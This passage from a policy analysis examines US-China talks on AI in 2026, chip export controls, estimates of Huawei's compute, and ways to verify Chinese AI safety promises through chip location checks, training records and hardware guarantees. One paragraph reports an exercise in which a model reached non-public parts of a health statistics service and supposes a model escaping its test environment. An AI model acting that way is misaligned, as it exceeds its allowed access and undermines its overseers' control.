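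Chinese commentary before the November session asked for rules on AI and left chips out. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, reported that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggested these subjects:

- Shared grades of AI risk, so that both sides mean the same thing by a "major risk" or a serious loss of control.
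- Rules for reporting incidents, including what to report, how fast, what information to share and what happens to a side that fails to report.
- A broader discussion in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice.

The second item would bind the two governments more tightly than anything they had announced. Some Chinese scholars expected less. The newsletter aisafetychina quoted a Tsinghua researcher who called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and preferred narrow steps, such as technical exchanges on safety testing and joint exercises. Guo, of the foreign ministry, said in late September that China wanted to keep talking to Washington but regarded the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

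### Shenzhen, November 2026

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. No American official has come closer to putting the subject of a safety commitment on the bilateral agenda, although exchanging methods would not oblige either country to use them.

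Six days later the Commerce Department announced its new limits on renting compute to Chinese companies abroad. The rule is dated 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen. Public accounts of what the two leaders agreed on AI differ.

Bessent's version is the most specific. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he described a narrower agreement, that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The first version would cover even an AI system that picks a single target, while the second would cover only large operations and might be satisfied by a single human approval at the start. Both versions appear in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and neither government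 has published a text that would show which is right. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

The official Chinese readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), is vaguer. Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. Trump named superintelligence, along with farm goods and energy, as an area for more cooperation. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call "constructive strategic stability", meaning the relationship as a whole. The readout has nothing on military AI or chips.

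The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from a third account, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which reads like an automated news summary. The phrase is in neither the Chinese readout nor Bessent's reported remarks, so it is weak evidence of an agreed set of rules. The article also reported that Trump had discussed superintelligence with Xi without defining it.

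Bessent said that Trump took a "very firm line" on chips and that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy. That suggests the subject came up, though it doesn't establish that Xi offered anything for a better chip. Bessent's reason for refusing better chips also conflicts with the idea of an exchange. He argued that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using. On this view, withholding chips is itself a safety measure, and selling them for a safety promise would weaken the protection that the promise is meant to provide. He also said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

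Beijing agreed to talk about human control in the same week that Washington tightened export controls. This lends some support to McGuire's argument that China will cooperate on AI where it sees an interest, without getting chips in return. But the support is modest because China gave up little, since promising not to let AI start a war takes nothing away from a government that has no plans to do so.

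It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November as planned. On 24 November, a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still carried a note that the next session was due that month. The article proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Neither government had publicly reported a session by early December. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the leaders' conversation there may have replaced the November session.

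Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit near Miami. Reuters expected them to settle tariff cuts there on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, along with the future of the tariff truce, though BigGo Finance reported that they had already agreed in Shenzhen to maintain the truce. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, as does BIS's suspension of the affiliates rule, the only American export control with a deadline in these talks. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy.

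### What each concession bought

Set side by side, the chip decisions and the AI agreements show almost no connection.

| Period | What Washington did on chips | What it received | What the two governments agreed on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November and December 2024 | Put its first controls on high-bandwidth memory | Nothing | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| July and August 2025 | Promised H20 licences again | 15% of Nvidia's H20 revenue in China, and possibly easier rare-earth supplies | Nothing |
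| December 2025 and January 2026 | Opened the way to H200 sales | 25% of the proceeds | Nothing |
| May 2026 | No new easing | Nothing | To hold an AI dialogue |
| September 2026 | No new easing | Nothing | An incident channel and a further session of the dialogue |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote access | Nothing | Human involvement in military decisions, by Bessent's account |

Washington tightened chip limits in the weeks around both agreements on human control of AI, and eased them when there was no AI dialogue. If the two governments had been quietly trading chip access for AI safety commitments, the limits should have eased around the time of the agreements.

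Neither government has officially proposed easing export controls in exchange for AI safety commitments, as far as the public record shows. Chinese officials have objected to the controls since Geneva without saying what safety commitments they would make in return, and American officials have sold access to chips without asking for any. A private offer remains possible, since leaders do not publish everything they discuss and the AI talks are now close enough to the trade talks for someone to make one. Brookings lists the AI dialogue's relationship to chip export controls among the unresolved issues.

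The AI agreements so far are also weak evidence of whether Beijing would demand chips in exchange for stricter commitments, because none of them requires a Chinese company to test a model, delay it or keep its weights private. Mallaby's proposal would require some of these measures, and neither government has said publicly what it would give or accept in return.

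## How much would looser controls be worth to China?

How much each concession is worth to China depends on what Chinese firms cannot yet make and how soon they will be able to make it. Finished AI chips would add compute as soon as data centres installed them. High-bandwidth memory would let Huawei and its Chinese rivals complete more of their own processors. Chipmaking tools would add little to Chinese chip output for the first year or two, then raise it for as long as they kept working.

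### What China makes now

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and data centres. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, meaning a chip's processing power divided by that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. It expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Because those chips are weak, the 2026 total amounts to only 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, or about 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range.

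McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in May 2026, expected China to make about 2% as much AI compute as US firms that year. This is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate, which compares one Chinese company with Nvidia. McGuire compares whole industries, so the US total also includes the large numbers of AI chips designed by other firms, such as Google.

In November 2026 Epoch AI also estimated the compute at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of the cooling equipment to calculate how much heat it could remove, and from that infers how much power the computers inside could draw. It assumes that each building held the chips Huawei was selling about four months before the building opened. The resulting estimate is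 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity.

Memory is a bigger constraint on Huawei than processors. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that TSMC made nearly three million processor dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls. The Decoder reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis no longer regards SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, as the main bottleneck. Chinese firms had built up more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before Washington restricted it in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026, and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only starting to produce HBM in quantity.

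Huawei has designed its newest chips around the shortage. The Ascend 950PR uses slower, more plentiful memory and handles the first stage of answering a query, when the chip reads the prompt. The Ascend 950DT uses the scarce HBM and handles the second stage, when the chip writes the answer piece by piece and must reread the model's weights each time. Both have less processing power than Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the dies smaller because too many large ones would be defective if made by SMIC, unlike TSMC.

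### A warehouse of H200s

The table compares the Nvidia chips at issue with two of Huawei's. BIS reviews exports case by case only for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000.

| Chip | TPP, approximate | Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | US licence status for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4.0 | Licences available since mid-2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
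| Nvidia B30A (proposed) | 30,000 | 4.0 | Trump declined to allow it |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 8.0 | Presumption of denial |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,000 | 3.2 | Chinese design |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4.0 | Chinese design |

The H20 has nearly as much memory bandwidth as the H200 but less than a sixth of its processing power, so only the H200 is good for training models as well as running them. The specifications of Huawei's Ascend 910C come fairly close to the H200's, but McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers got only about 60% of an H100's performance from the 910C. Under the roadmap Huawei published in 2025, it would not have a chip better than the H200 until the end of 2027. Huawei presented a faster schedule in September 2026, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026).

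In early November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong to enter mainland China (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026)). An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, with faster memory, so letting them in would add 600,000 H100-equivalents. That is 68% of Huawei's 880,000 for the year, or about eight months of its output.

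Some of Huawei's output depends on foreign memory that is running out. Epoch AI breaks the 1.5 million chips down by where their memory comes from, and its performance figures for each chip give these rough totals:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs with slower memory that Chinese firms can supply: 375,000 H100-equivalents.
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM: 120,000.
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM: 327,000.
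- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with smuggled HBM: 40,000.

The sum is 862,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's own total. Only the first two groups, about 495,000, could still be produced with Chinese memory alone. At that rate, the chips in Hong Kong would equal more than 14 months of production.

The comparison is rough. It probably understates the value of the H200s, because Nvidia's more mature software gets more work out of each chip. It also leaves out Huawei's Chinese rivals, such as Cambricon. Tom's Hardware reported that Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, though it competes with Huawei for SMIC's capacity and for HBM.

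The Reuters count of 600,000 chips may also be too high. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If that covered all 600,000, each chip would have sold for $4,000, a fifth of what Epoch AI assumes Huawei's weaker 950DT costs. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips as sold, or there were fewer chips in Hong Kong than Reuters' sources said. Whatever the true number, every 100,000 H200s add about as much compute as Huawei will make in six weeks of 2026.

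In December 2025, McGuire considered a much larger case, in which Nvidia sent China three million H200s in 2026. He calculated that China would gain more compute that year than it could otherwise make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Shared equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, the chips would let each company build a data centre almost three times as large as the biggest one then running.

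Washington could not recall the chips. They would also keep their value longer in China than in the United States, because the alternative in China is a Huawei chip that is only now approaching what Nvidia was selling in 2022.

### Memory for Huawei's own processors

Foreign memory would help Huawei most in the next two years. Epoch AI estimates that the old stockpile of 10 million stacks was enough for one to two million Ascend chips. If Washington allowed China to import another 10 million and Huawei put them into 910Cs, China would gain about 0.75 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is well over a year of Huawei's current output. The added computing power would come from Chinese processors running Chinese software. Huawei would need enough processor dies to go with the memory, so the gain would be spread over months.

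The gain could be far larger with unlimited memory. In a scenario from Epoch AI, Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories will supply to it, and its output that year rises from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion, but Huawei would not need to smuggle memory it could buy legally.

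However, being allowed to buy HBM would not guarantee that Huawei could get it. HBM is scarce everywhere, and Epoch AI reports that even Nvidia, the largest buyer, is cutting the memory specification of its next flagship chip. Huawei would have to outbid Nvidia or wait for the South Korean manufacturers to expand production.

The value of this concession will also fall as Chinese memory production grows. SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch AI uses, expects CXMT to raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. In 2026, Nvidia had about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei's Chinese suppliers could offer, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028.

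Washington could cut off memory again, and this would eventually hurt Huawei, which would need new memory stacks for every new chip. But the effect would be slow. Huawei was still building chips from its stockpile more than a year after the first control, in December 2024, and a buyer that expected another cutoff would stockpile again.

### Tools and the engineers who service them

As memory becomes less scarce, the weakness of Huawei's processors will become the main limit, and their performance depends largely on lithography. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. SMIC lacks the most advanced lithography machines and has to expose some layers several times on older ones, which slows production and raises costs. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC near its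 present level until at least the end of the decade, and doubts that China will build its own advanced machines before 2030.

Easing the tool controls could let SMIC buy more of the older machines and make more chips like the ones it makes today. It could also let SMIC buy ASML's most advanced machines and make better chips, which access to finished chips or memory would not enable Chinese industry to do. The benefit would come slowly in either case, since SMIC would have to install the machines and then learn to produce good chips on them. Memory makers such as CXMT would also gain from better access to tools.

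Reversing the concession would also take effect slowly. An installed lithography machine keeps printing chips after the seller's government reimposes controls, but it needs spare parts and visits from trained engineers. Rhodium Group wrote in July 2025 that gaps in the controls still allowed ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron to service equipment that SMIC relied on for advanced chips. Withdrawing that service would gradually reduce what the machines could do.

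The United States would need Dutch and Japanese cooperation to fully reverse a concession on tools. BIS had drafted a measure to force both countries to follow American limits on servicing. The power to reverse the concession would also weaken over time, as Chinese engineers learned to maintain the machines and Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC improved. ASML and Tokyo Electron argue that controls should be eased now because they speed up those rivals' progress.

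### Have the controls worked?

Mallaby estimates that Chinese labs are three to six months behind, which is close to McGuire's estimate of eight. They disagree about what the lead would be under different rules. Mallaby sees the small gap as a reason to trade the controls away. McGuire infers that the controls have many loopholes, and that closing those loopholes could widen the lead to 18 or 24 months.

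There is a good case that the controls have holes, and the clearest example is that Chinese firms can rent chips abroad. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian account of a report in the South China Morning Post, put Chinese firms' access to foreign clouds in 2026 at about 1 million H100-equivalents, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If that is right, Chinese companies could rent more compute abroad in 2026 than Huawei could make. Chinese labs have also smuggled chips and, by McGuire's account, copied the abilities of American models by training on their answers.

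McGuire's estimate of 18 or 24 months is harder to defend, because he does not show how he reached it. Huawei makes about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia, yet by his own count Chinese models are only eight months behind American ones. A further cut in compute might widen that gap a lot or very little. Tighter chip rules would also not stop a Chinese lab from training its models on an American model's answers.

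Mallaby's argument has a different weakness. He cares most about how quickly a country puts AI to work, but that also takes chips, because every user's request needs compute. Rhodium Group argued in discussing the H20 that compute for running models was arguably the more immediate bottleneck on China's AI ambitions. If Mallaby is right that speed of adoption matters most, the controls may hurt China more than the gap between the best American and Chinese models suggests.

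Better evidence will come soon, because the November rule on rented compute takes full effect in mid-February 2027. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia had started to hold its cloud partners to a 51% quota of non-Chinese business even before that rule. If McGuire is right, Chinese labs should begin to fall further behind in 2027. If they keep pace with much less rented compute, Mallaby's case for trading the controls away will be stronger, but Beijing will also have more reason to offer little in return.

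A third view, from Nvidia's Jensen Huang, is that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market (*NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, EconoTimes, 2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disagrees in the same article and would sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. Huang has a commercial interest in selling to China, and Huawei's problem for now is supply. In September it put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). By 2026, the Chinese government was also doing more than Washington to keep Nvidia's H200 out of Huawei's market.

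### Does Beijing want the goods?

Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips badly. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. But the Chinese government would negotiate the exchange, and it has repeatedly stopped its companies from buying what Washington allowed.

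Rhodium Group notes that Chinese energy-efficiency rules from 2024 technically barred data centres from installing Nvidia's H20 chip, though officials did not necessarily enforce them. After Washington promised export licences for the H20 in July 2025, Beijing advised companies to avoid it. That September, the investor news service GuruFocus reported that Nvidia had licences but had not yet shipped any H20s. Chinese officials had also raised fears that American chips contained hidden functions.

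McGuire thought the refusal was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, because he believed China was too short of compute to turn down usable chips except to get better ones. If it was a tactic, it succeeded, since Washington offered a better chip in December 2025.

Beijing's treatment of the H200 casts doubt on his explanation. By the spring of 2026 the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy it. The limit was 75,000 chips per company, or about 750,000 in all, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

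Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips. Still, nearly all of the licensed chips had yet to reach the mainland. Stan's September article repeats an earlier report, out of date by then, that no chips had shipped.

Chinese regulators decided on H200 imports case by case and required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which does not have the power to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

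The Information, a technology publication, reported in July that Chinese officials might let Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. For running models, officials wanted the companies to give priority to Chinese processors. If Beijing were holding out for a better offer, it would have little reason to treat training and running models differently. The distinction makes more sense as industrial policy, in which Beijing lets in foreign chips for the work that Chinese chips do worst and reserves the rest of the market for Huawei and Cambricon. Beijing could have both motives, since it loses little by leaving Washington unsure whether China would welcome a stronger chip.

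The experience of DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI developer, shows why training gets the exception. When it tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis found in September 2025 that most of DeepSeek's output also still came from Western chips. DeepSeek has since moved closer to Huawei. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) describes a reported plan to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. The report is thinly sourced, but if it is true, one customer would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

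Looser American rules would probably not end China's push for self-reliance. Rhodium Group gives two reasons. Chinese firms have learned that Washington can withdraw export permission, so they will keep a domestic supplier. And when Washington raises its export limit each time Chinese chips improve, improving those chips also gives China access to better American ones, which gives Beijing another reason to support Huawei.

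On 17 November Colette Kress, then standing in for Huang as Nvidia's chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). At a hearing on 3 December, senators questioned Huang mainly about chips smuggled into China (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

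More H200s would therefore be a poor offer, because Beijing can already get several hundred thousand by approving the imports, without promising anything about AI safety. Blackwell chips would be more tempting, because the B300 has nearly seven times the processing power of the Ascend 950 and no Chinese chip will match it for years. But if Beijing treated them as it has treated the H200, it would admit a limited number for training and block the rest.

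Imported memory fits the policy of self-reliance much better than imported AI chips do, because every stack would go into a Chinese chip. Beijing might limit memory imports too once CXMT can meet demand, so the offer would be most attractive before about 2028. Advanced lithography would stay attractive longest, since China has no substitute in sight this decade and the machines would strengthen the industry the policy is meant to build. Beijing has not published a ranking, so this one is inferred from what it has chosen to let in. Washington has the opposite preferences, and has agreed to sell the H200 while keeping the controls on memory and tools.

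## What could China promise, and could the promise be checked?

Imported memory or lithography machines would keep helping China for years, so Washington would want a promise it could keep checking for years. McGuire thinks no such promise exists, and wrote in his Council on Foreign Relations article that "any agreement would be impossible to verify". He gave no evidence for this, and it fits badly with a later paragraph, where he expects Beijing to comply once the American lead is wide enough because it "would fear detection and reprisal". Beijing would have reason to fear detection only if some breaches could be detected.

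Which breaches those are depends on the promise. There are five main candidates, running roughly from the one that asks least of China to the one that asks most:

- China warns the United States promptly when one of its models causes serious harm or comes close. A late, missing or false warning would be a breach.
- Chinese developers test each powerful model for agreed dangerous abilities before release. Releasing an untested model, or one that failed, would be a breach.
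- No Chinese company publishes the weights of a model above an agreed danger threshold.
- No Chinese company passes such a model, or chips bought under the deal, to a barred state or group. One copied file would be enough to break this promise.
- No developer uses more than an agreed amount of compute to train a model. Splitting a large run into several small ones would also count as a breach.

The United States and China have already promised each other to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and, according to Bessent, of major military operations. Outsiders cannot check these promises. Checking matters much more when a government could gain by cheating, and the United States has complained before about Chinese promises on missile exports.

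### What Beijing already requires at home

A promise to test models would build on rules that Chinese companies already follow. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, identified three as the most concrete: a 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms, 2022 rules on synthetic media, and draft rules on generative AI, the final version of which took effect in August 2023. Under the generative AI rules, a company that offers the Chinese public a chatbot able to influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator publishes lists of the services that have filed, so outsiders can see that a chatbot went through the process but not what the tests found.

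China's filing system requires developers to satisfy a government office before a public launch, and Washington has no equivalent. But the tests focus mainly on what a model says, such as whether its answers respect "core socialist values", and much less on whether it could help someone make a weapon. The rules also leave out models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad, so they would not prevent the exports that worried Mallaby.

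Newer measures are broader but require less of developers. An article added to the Cybersecurity Law requires the state to strengthen risk prevention and security supervision in AI, but sets no detailed duties, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. The national legislature included an AI law in its 2025 and 2026 work plans but has not published an official draft. In April 2026 ten government agencies issued trial measures on the ethics review of AI research. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* traces these measures to an approach in which institutions are the first to review their own work.

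The Chinese rules closest to a nonproliferation commitment are export controls on 23 AI technologies, which the commerce ministry proposed on 16 October 2026. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy abroad a model that contains restricted technology, but not to let foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)).

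The distinction between handing over a model and serving it from China would suit a deal well, because a company can still cut off a customer it serves. Open release is the weak point. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, which is hard to argue with, but it also promises simplified licensing for open-source exports. That promise matters more, because it suggests that Beijing means to approve most new releases. Still, a licensing office that handles open-source exports would be an obvious place to apply a danger threshold, if Beijing agreed to one. Reuters had reported in July that officials were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about possible limits on overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, and the Trivium China Podcast discussed how such talks could change the way Chinese companies release weights.

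Much of China's draft export controls protects Chinese secrets and does little for anyone else's safety. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports proposed bans on exporting the core technology of large models trained on "national key sensitive data" and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. Neither ban would cover a model that is good at hacking but was trained on public data. Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November.

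### Promises about incidents and releases

The incident channel already exists on paper. By mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly who would staff it or which incidents would qualify. Until they settle which incidents qualify, the promise is hard to break, because Beijing could stay silent about almost any incident and say it did not qualify.

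With a definition in place, detecting an incident would depend on where the harm occurred. During an internal OpenAI exercise in June 2026, a model accessed non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. If a Chinese model did the same to an American agency, the agency might find traces in its own records, and Washington would know whether China had warned it. But if a model escaped its test environment inside a Chinese lab and went no further, nobody abroad would see it. McGuire is right about such incidents, which are also the ones other labs could learn from with the least harm done.

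A promise to test models before release could also be checked only in part. Once a model is public, American experts can run the agreed tests themselves. If a new Chinese model readily explains how to make a pathogen more contagious, its developer either skipped the test or ignored the result, and the difference hardly matters to Washington. But outsiders cannot see a model that a company keeps for its own use or gives privately to a ministry.

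Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. That would help with checking China's promises, because American testers can only detect that a Chinese developer has broken a commitment if both sides use comparable tests.

McGuire's claim is weakest on open weights, because American companies and agencies would download any published model within hours. The two governments would first have to agree on the threshold, which is the difficulty Jack Goldsmith raised about any AI treaty. Checking a release against it would then be ordinary laboratory work.

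Someone could strip out the data showing the files' origin and publish them anonymously, and Beijing could blame a leak. Anyone who discovered the release would also be too late to undo the harm, so a negotiator might want Beijing to have more at stake than one bad release.

### Diverted chips and copied models

Chips are physical objects that sellers can number and track. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring chips, verifying claims about them or enforcing limits on them. The possible ratings were "currently deployable", "near-term" (needing engineering but no basic research), "requires R&D" and "speculative". They rest on one researcher's reading of the published literature, so classified work could be further along.

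A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a key that only it holds and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Nothing travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes one millisecond must come from a chip within 150 kilometres. A chip can seem further away by delaying its reply, but it cannot seem closer. Suppose a Chinese buyer says its chips are in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, and a server there times them. If the buyer had sent them on to Pyongyang, about 1,200 kilometres away, no reply could arrive in under eight milliseconds.

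Ansari rates the software version of this check as near-term. By one estimate, it would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already contains a secure component that could do the signing. The April Chatham House comment describes a bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, that would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations.

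Checking chips' locations by how quickly they respond would expose resale to North Korea or Iran, but not a move from a commercial data centre to a military laboratory across town, because the chips would still respond on time. Better engineering would not remove this limit. Precise checks would also need servers inside China, which would require Beijing's permission. Inspectors with a registry of serial numbers would have to catch what the checks miss.

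Model files are much harder to track. Ansari notes that frontier models can reach terabytes, which may make it somewhat easier for a company to spot theft on its own network. That doesn't help a foreign government when the company itself hands over the files. American intelligence might learn of the transfer from an informant or an intercepted message, or only when the model was used in an attack.

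The October draft would help a little, because a licensing office would have a list of lawful transfers that it could share with Washington. The list would catch careless companies but would be useless if the Chinese state were cheating. McGuire's claim therefore holds for secret transfers of models, as far as any agreed inspection goes, but not for resold chips.

### Limits on training runs

The last promise is by far the hardest to check, and the pacing deal that Goldstein and Salib want would depend on it. The European Union's AI Act shows what a limit might look like. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and it relies on developers to report their own figures.

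A training run of 10²⁵ calculations is now small. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. Training commonly uses 16-bit numbers, so dividing by 16 gives roughly 1,000 trillion calculations a second. Ten thousand H200s at full speed would reach 10²⁵ in about 12 days. At Epoch AI's central estimate, Huawei's Horinger campus could do it in under a day and a half. Real training runs are slower, but inspectors still could not count on arriving during one. They would need to know where the chips were and have a trustworthy record of their use.

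As a basic step, China could declare its large data centres and the chips in each. American analysts would compare the list with what they can see from outside. Infrared images can expose an undeclared data centre by its heat, and electricity use gives a rough figure for compute. These checks can establish that a site exists but leave its capacity uncertain by a factor of about four, as with Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger. Analysts would also learn little about what the site is used for, since a climate simulation can draw power much as a training run does.

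Inspectors could then visit, count the chips and read the power meters. Ansari rates such visits as deployable today. Software can also tell AI training from other work, with 95% accuracy across ten model designs in one set of tests. But nobody has systematically tested the software on operators who were trying to hide their activity, and inspections haven't been systematically tested against such operators either. An audit strict enough to defeat active deception would involve surprise visits, continuous monitoring and destroying sample chips to examine them, which is not yet feasible according to the literature Ansari reviews.

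Records of training runs would address the past. In the version that Ansari describes, drawing on earlier proposals, the check would go like this:

1. While a model trains, the chips save its weights at intervals. The developer also logs which data it used.
2. Software on the chip turns each saved set of weights into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes, and stores it or sends it to a server the inspectors trust. The weights themselves stay with the developer.
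3. Inspectors choose some of the chips at random and compare their logs with the developer's account.
4. On a computer cluster that both sides trust, they repeat a stretch of the training from one saved point and see whether they arrive at the next.

Checking training records would not require China to hand over its models. But the methods are still heuristic, with no proof that a forged record couldn't fool them, and no one has a version that works at the scale of frontier training. The parties would also have to build a computing cluster that neither could tamper with.

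The most ambitious idea is to build the check into the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in Part III of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), describe how rival states could use this approach. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a small guarantee processor, which would monitor every instruction and all the data going in and out. The processor could count the calculations, prevent double counting and sign a statement of the total. If someone opened the enclosure, it would erase its secret keys and might also burn out fuses to disable the chip permanently. Because the processor would account for all the chip's work, it could also support a claim that the chip did not take part in a forbidden run.

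A rival would have to trust the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that experts from both sides could justify every design choice to each other, or that each bloc could build its own processor and the device would lock unless the two processors agreed. Doubling the parts would raise overhead, but they think a rise from, say, 5% to 10% would be bearable. Both sides would also watch the factories and examine a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in every thousand and a cheat had altered 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 5,000 altered devices, it would be over 99%.

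This kind of sampling suits a limit on training, because breaking the limit takes many altered chips. It is much less suited to a ban on transferring models, since one altered device might be enough to extract a model. Ansari adds that a state laboratory could probably defeat individual chips by physical means but could not afford to do it thousands of times. The larger danger from a state is a weakness planted in the design or at the factory.

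| Check | What it would show | Readiness, by Ansari's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Which chips are in a declared building | Works now |
| Power readings | That a large site exists, and roughly its size | Works now, for coarse detection |
| Workload classifiers | Whether chips are training a model | Works now if operators cooperate; near-term if they hide |
| Chip registry | Who should hold each chip | Near-term |
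| Location checks by software | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Training records | How a developer trained a model | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processors and on-chip counters | How much compute a chip used, and for what | Requires R&D |
| Joint approval, in which a large run starts only if several governments sign | That nobody began a large run alone | Speculative |

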